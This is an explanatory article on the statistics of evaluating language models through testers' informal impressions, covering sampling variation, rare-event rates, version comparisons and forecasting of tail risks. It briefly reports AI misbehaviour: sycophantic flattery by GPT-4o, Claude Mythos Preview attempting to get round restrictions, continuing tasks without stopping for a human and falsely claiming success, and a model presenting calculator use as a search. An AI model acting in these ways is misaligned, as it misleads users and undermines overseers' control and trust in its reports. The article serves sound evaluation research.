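# How reliable are expert testers' impressions of language models?

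## What testers do and what their impressions are meant to measure

A language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, working out each word from all the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and the companies behind them release new versions several times a year. Before a release, a company needs to know how the new version behaves. It learns this partly from automatic tests that produce scores, and partly from experienced staff who talk to the model for a while and tell their colleagues what it is like. They might report that it is warmer than the last version, too quick to agree, or unusually prone to using bullet points. People in the industry informally call this a vibe check. The tester's impression is an overall judgement that follows no fixed scoring procedure.

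Expert testers' impressions can influence whether millions of people get a new model. They are based on a few conversations that the tester chose, with a model that may answer the same question differently if asked again. How much to trust these impressions depends partly on what they are meant to measure, which the people who rely on them have left rather vague.

### Vibe checks in practice

OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users. The article describes several checks that a new version of a model goes through before launch. Offline evaluations run the new version on fixed sets of questions in maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mainly test whether a malicious user could do harm with it, and also how it answers on subjects such as suicide. A/B tests give it to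 a small number of users and compare aggregate figures, such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, with those for the current version.

Vibe checks, which OpenAI lists under spot checks and expert testing, are meant to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, almost by heart. They spend significant time with each new model and assess whether it seems helpful, respectful and faithful to the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this involves "judgment and taste".

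If a vibe check is valuable because it catches what existing metrics miss, those metrics cannot settle whether a tester is right when the tester's impression conflicts with them. It would help to know how the tester reached that impression, but OpenAI does not say how many conversations testers have, what range of subjects they cover, or how it combines the views of several testers.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is more guarded, though not consistently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the tests of that model, has a chapter of staff impressions. Anthropic asks readers to take these as "illustrative, rather than as evidence" for or against the formal evaluations, and warns that even confident statements "might not hold in another setting". Yet an earlier chapter places casual staff reports under the heading of primary behavioural evidence, so the status of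 an impression seems to depend on the chapter. The inconsistency is partly excusable because Anthropic sets counts from automated monitoring right beside those reports.

The best description of testers' work outside the large laboratories comes from van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*. They interviewed 19 practitioners for 45 to 60 minutes each between February and May 2025. Most build products on top of existing models, such as a legal research tool or a training chatbot, so they judge a whole product rather than a bare model before its release. Twelve described starting with vibe checks, and one called the checks "irreplaceable". Only three could explain with any clarity what they did. One of the more methodical, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for many fictional characters, asked herself whether each reply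 would sound like a real person if spoken aloud, and entered a mark out of ten in a very large spreadsheet. Another used the vibe check only to work out what to look for, then generated a larger batch of replies under varied prompts and settings for users to rate.

Fifteen of the 19 also relied on subject experts. Lawyers checked legal answers, and interior designers scored the accuracy of a retail product. Van der Maden and colleagues describe these experts as "living benchmarks", people a team consults repeatedly to tell whether the product is improving or going wrong. But unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, an expert may judge differently over time. They list this shift in an evaluator's standards, called "criteria drift", among the known problems of human evaluation.

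Even a sound impression can be hard to act on. Seventeen of the practitioners had trouble turning their findings into improvements, which is the gap in the study's title. A young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronizing. Nobody on the team had noticed this, and they accepted her point, but they couldn't tell from the word "patronizing" whether to change the instructions, the persona or the length of the replies.

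Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to how language models work, and that researchers should support them instead of waiting for better metrics to replace them. Their interviews show that practitioners find the checks hard to do without. The interviews cannot establish whether the judgements are accurate, because they recorded what people said about their own work. The researchers also recruited through professional networks, which probably favoured people with an interest in evaluation. Technical users make vibe checks too. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues report that 82% of the 51 people they surveyed had tried it.

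### Why one prompt gives many replies

The first difficulty for any tester is that a model chooses its words partly at random. At each step it scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the highest-scoring token. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature). If there are only two possible tokens and one scores a point higher, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the model picks it almost every time.

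One randomly chosen word early in a model's reply can change the rest of it. If a model is asked whether a business plan is any good, a reply that opens with "Great" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "Honestly". *LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool that sends one prompt to a model repeatedly, and in its example three runs produced replies of 442, 409 and 368 words. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating a prompt at temperature 0.7 produced a new answer on almost every run.

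Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation in a model's replies but does not eliminate it. In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 9%. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the setting removes the deliberate randomness but not quite all randomness, and replies can still diverge where two candidates are nearly tied. Some models that reason before answering do not accept temperature 0.

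Differently worded replies can still show the same behaviour, as when two replies share hardly a sentence but flatter the user equally. Averages over many questions also vary far less than single replies. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that when an Arabic-centred model was run three times on each benchmark, changing only the random seed, almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The exceptions tended to be small tests. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation across runs averaged 3.1 points. A tester's afternoon of conversations is usually smaller than even these small tests.

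The prompt matters as well as the draw. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and odd spacing lowered accuracy by several points, even for Claude Opus 4.5, then among the strongest commercial models, while paraphrases did little damage. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 ways of framing the prompt and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong because their phrasing was unexpected. The two results are reasonably consistent, since a model that handles a rephrased question may still do worse on a garbled one. Both concern performance on benchmarks, however, and testers often report on tone or manner, where wording could have a larger or smaller effect.

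Besides the last message, a prompt includes the whole conversation so far, any hidden instructions and, in some products, stored notes about the user. OpenAI observed that these notes sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A tester with a year of history may therefore see different behavior from the same model than a tester with a new account.

### From single replies to a behaviour rate

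A model can reply differently to the same prompt, so a statement like "the model flatters people" needs to include how often this happens. The natural measure is the behaviour rate, the share of conversations in which the model shows the behaviour. This rate has no definite value until someone specifies the prompt distribution, which is the range of prompts the judgement is meant to cover and how often each kind occurs. The behaviour rate is then the average probability of the behaviour across the kinds of prompt, weighted by each kind's share of the distribution.

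Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of conversations about personal decisions and in 1% of conversations about code. If a tenth of users' conversations are about personal decisions and the rest are about code, the model flatters users in 2.9% of conversations overall (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01). A tester who splits conversations with the same model equally between the two subjects will see flattery in about 10.5% of them. The tester can judge every conversation correctly and still find a higher rate, because personal decisions make up a larger share of the tester's conversations than of users'.

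Published behaviour rates show how much depends on that choice. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview and its earlier versions tried to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, meaning single outputs of the model, across the large volume of work by its staff that it monitored. Anthropic also measured a rate on a single question. It asked the model 25 times whether it endorsed the document that sets out the model's intended values, and the model said "yes" in its opening sentence every time.

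OpenAI now tries to estimate such rates for ordinary use before it releases a model. In its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers give an unreleased model realistic conversation contexts and count how often each problem appears in its replies. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the work covered roughly 1.3 million conversations across four models. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their predictions before looking at any data from real use, so that they could not adjust them to fit the outcome.

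A tester's impression combines an informal guess at numbers of this kind with a verdict. A tester who calls a model "too quick to agree" means that it agrees often and that it ought to agree less. The claim about frequency has a right answer once someone has fixed the prompt distribution and decided what counts as agreeing. The verdict depends on taste and on a standard such as the Model Spec, so two testers could count the same number of agreeable replies and still disagree about whether to release the model.

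### What a tester may be claiming

Testers' reports tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

Testers make a modest claim when they report that a behaviour can happen. A single saved conversation proves it, provided that the reply is what it appears to be and the record includes everything the model was given. Showing that a behaviour does not happen is harder. Before allowing Claude Mythos Preview into its internal coding tools, Anthropic gave a small group 24 hours to test an early version for dangerous behaviour. The group missed the most worrying behaviours, which were found only in later, monitored use. Anthropic's explanation is partly that many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes many transcripts, and partly that a small group could not reproduce the variety of real work.

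Saying that a model often behaves a certain way is a claim about a rate, and it needs a count of conversations, including those without the behaviour, and a stated prompt distribution. Staff feedback rarely comes with either. The clearest theme in the feedback on the final Mythos Preview was that it continued tasks when it should have stopped for a human. That is useful to know, but people chose what to write down, so the fault could be common, or uncommon but very annoying.

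A tester who says "this version is worse than the last" is comparing two rates. Chance can affect both, and the comparison requires matching prompts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a test in which each of several AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, was run ten times under identical settings. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a three-point gain on one run could be pure luck. Testers also often have to rely on their memory of the old version from other conversations on other subjects. Testers of Mythos Preview who knew the earlier Claude models well called it the first to follow through on correcting its own mistakes. A third-party evaluation gave it and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the same tasks and found that Mythos Preview made fewer false claims of success. Because the tasks were the same,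 that finding is much better evidence for a comparison than the testers' impressions, even if the testers were right.

### Where the errors come from

A tester can go wrong in five ways, and longer testing reliably reduces only the error from chance. Incidents in which later measurement confirmed or refuted an impression are evidence about all five, as is research on when experience improves people's judgement. The other evidence differs for each source of error.

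- Chance in the replies: another draw might have produced another answer. Statistical theory gives the likely size of this error for any number of independent conversations, and repeated runs of the same prompt show how variable a given model is.
- Choice of prompts: testers ask about what interests or worries them, and users may ask about something else. Experiments that vary the wording and subject of prompts show how far a result travels.
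- Differences between testers: two people can read the same reply and judge it differently. Agreement studies, in which several people rate the same material, measure how much.
- Memory and order: a startling reply may outweigh thirty ordinary ones, and the first conversation may colour the rest. The relevant evidence comes mostly from psychological experiments on how people sum up a series of experiences.
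- Expectation: a tester who has heard that the new version is friendlier may find it friendlier. Experiments that attach different labels to the same material measure this effect, and comparisons that hide which model wrote which reply can remove much of it.

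## How many conversations it takes to see a behaviour and estimate its rate

If a tester judges every reply correctly and their conversations fairly represent what users will ask, only chance can mislead them, and simple probability gives the size of the problem. Real testers do worse, so the numbers below are close to a best case.

### The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once

Suppose a behaviour appears in each conversation with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it appears in none of n conversations is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the rate is 1%, a tester who holds 20 conversations has a 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, chance of seeing the behaviour.

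If a behaviour appears in a conversation with probability p, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Behaviour rate | Chance of seeing it in 20 conversations | Conversations for a 50% chance | Conversations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 14 | 59 |
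| 1% | 18% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 693 | 2,995 |

An afternoon of 20 or 30 conversations will usually reveal something the model does a tenth of the time, but will probably miss something it does one time in a hundred, which would still affect 10,000 of every million conversations after release. The table's figures apply only if the tester recognizes the behaviour whenever it occurs. A tester who notices it only half the time needs 598 conversations, not 299, for a 95% chance of catching a 1% behaviour.

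Testers nevertheless tend to find some fault, because a model can have many. If it has ten unrelated faults, each with a rate of 1%, a tester has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them in 20 conversations. Which one they see is largely luck. After one tester has found a particular fault, a second tester with 20 conversations still has an 82% chance of missing it, even if the two are equally skilled and have identical standards. If five testers hold 20 conversations each and pool their findings, the chance that at least one of them sees a given 1% fault rises to 63%, provided they don't all try the same prompts.

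### When the behaviour never appears

If a tester holds 20 conversations and the model flatters nobody, the rate of flattery could be zero, but a model that flatters people occasionally would often produce the same result. Statisticians usually calculate the rate at which the probability of seeing no flattery in 20 conversations would fall to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 14%.

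When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation simplifies to n × p ≈ −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it familiar in medicine with a 1983 paper on interpreting zero counts. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero or had not yet had a disaster of their own with a procedure. They recommend it for samples above 30. At 30 it gives 10%, against an exact figure of 9.5%, and at 20 it gives 15%, which is still usable.

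*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives an example that applies well to model testing. A hospital short of heart monitors starts putting low-risk patients in ordinary beds. After six months, none of the first 100 has come to harm, but by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as 3%.

The upper bound marks the point above which a clean record is serious evidence against a rate, so it is not a best guess. A flattery rate of 3.4% would produce 20 clean conversations half the time, and lower rates would do so more often.

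Some statisticians think the bound is the wrong thing to report. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people usually know something about an event before they start counting and should use that knowledge. The article concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Cautious upper bounds can do harm when someone later uses them to make a decision.

Testers who have used earlier versions of a model don't start from complete ignorance, but their experience helps less than it might seem. Suppose a tester's experience is equivalent to about 100 conversations and suggests a rate near 1%. A standard Bayesian calculation, which combines a prior belief with new data, then puts the upper bound on the rate at 3.0% before any testing and 2.5% after 20 conversations in which the behaviour doesn't appear. Nearly all the reassurance comes from assuming that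 the new version resembles the old ones, which is what the tester was supposed to check.

### Estimating a rate from a small count

Suppose the model flatters the user in 3 of the 20 conversations. The observed share is 15%, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

The textbook 95% interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. With 3 of 20, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20), or 8 percentage points, so the interval runs from −0.6% to 30.6%. A rate can't be negative, so the lower limit is a sign that something has gone wrong. The result is worse with 0 of 20, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. Taken literally, that would mean 20 clean conversations prove the model never flatters anyone.

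Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these problems are part of a broader failure of textbook intervals. They simulated 80,000 sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 test results with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Textbook intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 results, and less often with fewer.

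The Wilson interval is one of the two replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. The textbook method calculates the standard error from the observed share, which may be far from the true rate. Wilson's method instead calculates the standard error that each possible true rate would imply, and keeps every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) of p. For 3 of 20, this gives an interval of about 5% to 36%. The lowest rate it keeps is 5.2%, where the margin of 9.8 points just reaches up to the observed 15%. The highest is 36.0%, where the margin of 21.0 points just reaches down to 15%.

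Their other recommendation is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. It gives almost the same range for 3 of 20, and an upper bound of 13% for 0 of 20, so the choice between the two intervals makes little difference.

The width of the range matters much more. A model that flatters people in 5% of conversations behaves very differently from one that does so in 36%, and finding flattery in 3 of 20 conversations is compatible with either rate. The range narrows slowly as conversations are added, and halving its width takes about four times as many. Finding flattery in 30 of 200 conversations would give a range of about 11% to 21%, which is good enough for many purposes but takes ten times the work.

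All these intervals also assume that the tester did not decide when to stop by looking at the results. Informal testers often break this assumption, because people naturally stop and write to their colleagues once they have seen something striking. Suppose testers keep going until a behaviour first appears and then report one divided by the number of conversations so far. If the true rate is 1%, their reports will average about 4.7%, because some testers will see the behaviour on the second or third try and report very high rates.

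### Why one example and many clean conversations are unequal evidence

A single clear example proves that a behaviour can happen but gives little information about how often it does. If a tester sees it once in 20 conversations, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate is about 1% to 24%, so the behaviour may be common, or it may be rare and the tester happened to see it.

Clean conversations are even weaker evidence, because it takes many of them to show even that a behaviour is rare. Forty clean conversations are consistent with a rate of 7%. A tester needs 299 to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to say that it is below 0.1%. Few people have 3,000 conversations with a model before its release, and some of those who did would stop paying attention before the end.

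Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that one good reply can be misleading. They used 313 harmful requests, such as how to trick people into giving away their banking details, and didn't word them to get round a model's training. They first collected one reply to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose to 74.0%. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Two of the models also swapped order by this measure above about 1,000 replies per request.

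These figures are uncertain because an automatic judge decided which replies were harmful. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false flags don't fully explain the results. Whatever the exact percentages, a model that refuses a request once may well comply on some later attempt.

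The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 replies per model to 90 prompts and counted failures under three definitions. The strictest counted only harmful replies, the next added failures to refuse, and the loosest also added gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, so the comparison between the two models depended on the definition.

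### Searching for trouble and sampling ordinary use

Experienced testers try situations in which they expect a model to misbehave, and rarely pick prompts at random. This approach, called adversarial testing, is often an excellent way to find rare behaviour.

Suppose that users falsely claim to be doctors in 1% of a model's conversations, and that the model gives in to them in 10% of those. The problem then occurs in 0.1% of all conversations. A tester who samples ordinary conversations needs 2,995 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it, while a tester who suspects the problem and pretends to be a doctor every time needs 29.

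Testing with prompts chosen to provoke a behaviour doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. If a tester falsely claims to be a doctor in 30 conversations and the model gives in during 3, 10% is a reasonable estimate for people who make that false claim. Multiplying it by the share of users who do this would give the overall rate, but the tester seldom knows that share. Estimating a rate is even harder for testers who vary their tactics until something works, because nobody knows what population of conversations their prompts represent.

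Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deliberately searching for failures can also mislead. It can find failures so unusual that no user would ever meet them, and it can miss common ones if the searcher looks in the wrong place.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a simulation of ordinary use with a set of challenging prompts. OpenAI's simulation gives an unreleased model a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations as context, and the researchers used it to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The challenging prompts came from OpenAI's existing test set and are real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave.

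When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the random sample predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the challenging prompts did not test for anything else. The gap is still striking because both sets came from real users and differed mainly in how OpenAI had selected them.

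The random sample was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4 it beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, but overall it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, so collecting more conversations would not have fixed it.

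Even with samples this large, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the at-least-once formula, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, which seems right. It also suggests that a human tester with only 20 conversations should aim them at possible failures, because they might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to count, whereas 20 random conversations would estimate the ordinary rate very badly.

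### Forecasting behaviours too rare to see

A company that expects its model to have a billion conversations cannot run a billion in advance, so several groups have tried to extrapolate from small samples. Jones and colleagues start from the observation that a harmless reply doesn't show how likely a harmful one was. One prompt may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful reply and another a one-in-a-billion chance, yet a single reply to each will almost certainly be harmless. They therefore measure the probability itself, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. If n prompts have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). When all the probabilities are equal, this is the same as the earlier at-least-once formula.

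Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest prompts, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability p of producing the behaviour into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in a small set and extend it to estimate how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be.

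The researchers tested their forecasting method on Claude models with machine-written requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Forecasts for the single riskiest request, over a range of sample sizes, were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the ones that weren't within a factor of ten must have been far off on average.

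A tester in a chat window could not easily copy this. In most of the experiments, the behaviour was one fixed harmful sentence, so the researchers could calculate its probability directly from the model's word probabilities. When they instead counted any reply with useful instructions as harmful, they had to generate at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million replies in all.

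Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling to measure such probabilities with fewer replies. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that misbehaves often, collect replies from that version, and correct for the alteration. Suppose that 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and that the altered model was 1,000 times more likely than the original to produce each one. Each counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply, so the estimate for the original model is 50 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Across their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

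*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that samples only from the original model, without building a second one. The method repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for the rare event.

Testers still need the right prompts. Jones and colleagues assumed that users would send more requests than the evaluation contained, but of the same kinds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts can fail when real use includes a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacks, and that common inputs may reveal almost nothing about how the model handles that kind. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of replies that use extreme amounts of computing resources in 12 models. The estimates varied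 substantially with both the model and the range of prompts.

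## How many conversations it takes to notice a change between versions

Noticing a change between two versions of a model takes more conversations than estimating one version's rate, because chance affects both results. Suppose a tester holds 20 conversations with each version, using the same prompts, and sees flattery once with the old version and four times with the new one. Many testers would report this increase from 5% to 20%. But if both versions flattered users in 12.5% of conversations, the counts would still differ by three or more in over a fifth of such comparisons.

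### Power and the size of a change

The power of a comparison is the probability of detecting a change of a given size if it exists. It depends on the number of conversations, the size of the change, and how much risk of a false alarm the tester will accept. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a change, in either direction, when there is none. They also commonly aim for 80% power, which means missing a real change of the chosen size one time in five.

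Suppose the behaviour rate is p₁ in the old version and p₂ in the new one, and p̄ is the average of the two. The number of conversations needed with each version is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power, because 80% of a bell curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre. For a rise from 10% to 30%, p̄ is 0.2, and the two terms in the square brackets are 1.11 and 0.46. The square of their sum is 2.46, and dividing by 0.2² gives 61.6, which rounds up to 62 conversations with each version.

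| Rate in the old version | Rate in the new version | Conversations with each version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 39 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,141 |

A patient tester can notice dramatic changes between versions, but not the doubling of an uncommon fault, even though that might matter a great deal to users. If a model has a million conversations a day and the share with a fault rises from 2% to 4%, there are 20,000 more bad conversations every day. A tester would need 2,282 conversations in all to have a good chance of noticing that rise.

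The same formula gives the smallest increase a tester can reliably detect with a fixed number of conversations. If the old rate is 5%, a tester who has 20 conversations with each version can reliably detect an increase only if the new rate is at least about 41%. With 100 conversations per version, the new rate must be at least about 17%. With 20 per version, the chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10% is less than 10%. These figures use a bell-curve approximation, which somewhat overstates the chance of detection with so few conversations.

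Small comparisons also exaggerate the changes they do detect. With 20 conversations per version, the smallest difference that passes this test is zero conversations in one version and four in the other, or 20 percentage points. If the true change is from 5% to 10%, any tester who detects it will report a change at least four times the true size.

A tester who notices no change has also learned little. If each version flatters the user in 2 of 20 conversations, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the true difference extends about 20 percentage points in either direction. The flattery rate could have changed quite a lot even if the versions seem the same to the tester.

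A company needs fewer test conversations if it already knows the old version's rate from monitoring many thousands of conversations. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then takes about 185 conversations with the new version, instead of 435 with each, because the old version's rate has little sampling error. This works only if the monitored conversations and the test conversations cover the same range of prompts.

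### Preferences between paired replies

Testers can instead read two replies to the same prompt, one from each version, and say which they prefer. If the versions are equally good, each should win about half the time. When the tester would prefer one version in a share p of all such pairs, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

| True preference for the better version | Pairs of replies |
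|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

A tester can detect a strong preference in an afternoon. With 20 paired comparisons, the tester's true preference for one version has to be about 80% to give an 80% chance of detecting it. A 14 to 6 result isn't decisive, because two identical versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

Every pair gives some information about which version a tester prefers, whereas most conversations reveal nothing about a rare fault. But preferences don't measure how often a fault occurs. A tester could prefer the new version in 70% of pairs because it writes better, even though it gives dangerous advice twice as often as the old one. The figures also assume that the tester doesn't know which version wrote which reply, since a tester who knows may be judging the label rather than the reply.

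### Watching many traits at once

The calculations so far assume that the tester is looking for one particular change. Real testers notice whatever stands out, such as the length of the replies, the jokes, the bullet points or the apologies. The more traits they might notice, the more likely it is that at least one will differ by chance.

If a tester watches 20 independent traits, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one trait will seem to have changed between versions when none has. On average, there will be one false alarm.

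A language model's traits are not fully independent. A model that becomes more talkative may also use more bullet points and apologize more. Related traits tend to raise false alarms together, so the chance of at least one is lower than if the traits were independent. But informal testers rarely limit themselves to a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose a tester compares 20 conversations with each version and reports any trait that appears in at least three more conversations with one version than with the other. For a trait that both versions show 10% of the time, the risk of a false alarm is 18%. With 20 such traits, all independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%.

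The standard correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of traits. A tester who watches 20 traits would allow each a risk of 0.25%, which keeps the overall risk at or below 5%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% then takes 118 conversations with each version instead of 62. The correction also requires a list of the traits, and people who are just forming an impression can't say how many things they would have remarked on.

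### Stopping when a difference appears

Stopping at a striking result can distort a comparison between versions just as it distorts an estimate of one rate, even if the tester watches a single trait. A tester who sees no clear difference after 20 conversations with each version may hold a few more, check again, and stop as soon as a difference appears. The measured difference rises and falls by chance as conversations accumulate, so the tester stops when it happens to be large and never learns whether it would have faded.

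If a tester checks the results after each equal batch of conversations and applies the 5% rule every time, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. The risk rises more slowly than it does for separate traits because each check includes all the earlier conversations. But a tester who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to find a difference eventually, even between two identical versions.

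The usual remedy is to set the number of conversations beforehand. Testers who want to be able to stop early can plan a fixed number of looks at the results and apply a stricter rule at each. With five looks, allowing about a 1.6% risk of a false alarm at each keeps the overall risk at 5%.

### Stating a suspicion and testing it afresh

Testers can still watch just as many traits and pay attention to surprises, which are the main reason for having a person talk to the model. But they shouldn't also count the conversations that prompted a suspicion as evidence for it. A tester picks out a trait because it looked unusual in those conversations, so it will look unusual there whether or not the model has changed.

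Testers can solve this problem by checking a suspected difference in new conversations. After exploring freely, the tester chooses the most worrying difference and, before going any further, writes down what counts as the behaviour, which prompts to use, and how many conversations to have with each version. Only the new conversations count towards the result. If nothing has changed, the risk of a false alarm is 5%, whether the tester originally watched five traits or 500.

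Suppose a tester suspects that the new version apologizes too much. The tester could run 62 new conversations with each version, on prompts chosen in advance, and have a colleague count the replies that apologize for something that wasn't a mistake. This test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in such replies from 10% to 30%. It would probably miss a rise from 10% to 15%, so a negative result would show only that a large increase is unlikely.

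### A formal detector of any difference

Computers can compare two models without anyone choosing in advance which trait to compare. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a method for customers of companies that run other organizations' models. Such a company may compress a model to save money, or otherwise alter it, without telling anyone. The customer sends the same prompts to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source.

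The method measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. It averages this count over pairs of replies from the trusted copy, pairs from the service, and pairs with one reply from each. The test statistic is the sum of the two within-source averages minus twice the between-source average. For example, if both within-source averages are 12 and the between-source average is 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the sources were identical, it would be close to zero.

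To check whether 6 is more than chance would produce, a customer can split all the replies at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic. After a thousand random splits, the p-value is the share that give a value of at least 6. A small p-value means that chance would rarely produce so large a difference between the trusted copy's replies and the service's.

In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts and collected an average of 10 continuations per prompt from each source, each up to 50 tokens long. With these 250 continuations per source, their test had a median power of 77.4% against several alterations, including compression and a hidden statistical watermark. It did much worse when the only change was a mild reduction in numerical precision. It also detected more than half the time that a model had been given a little extra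 training on computer code, though none of the prompts involved code.

A tester would need 435 conversations per version to detect a rise in one fault from 5% to 10%. The detector needs only 250 short replies because it uses every token, while a tester counting flattery gets one yes or no from each conversation. But the detector's result is much less informative, because a small p-value doesn't describe how the versions differ.

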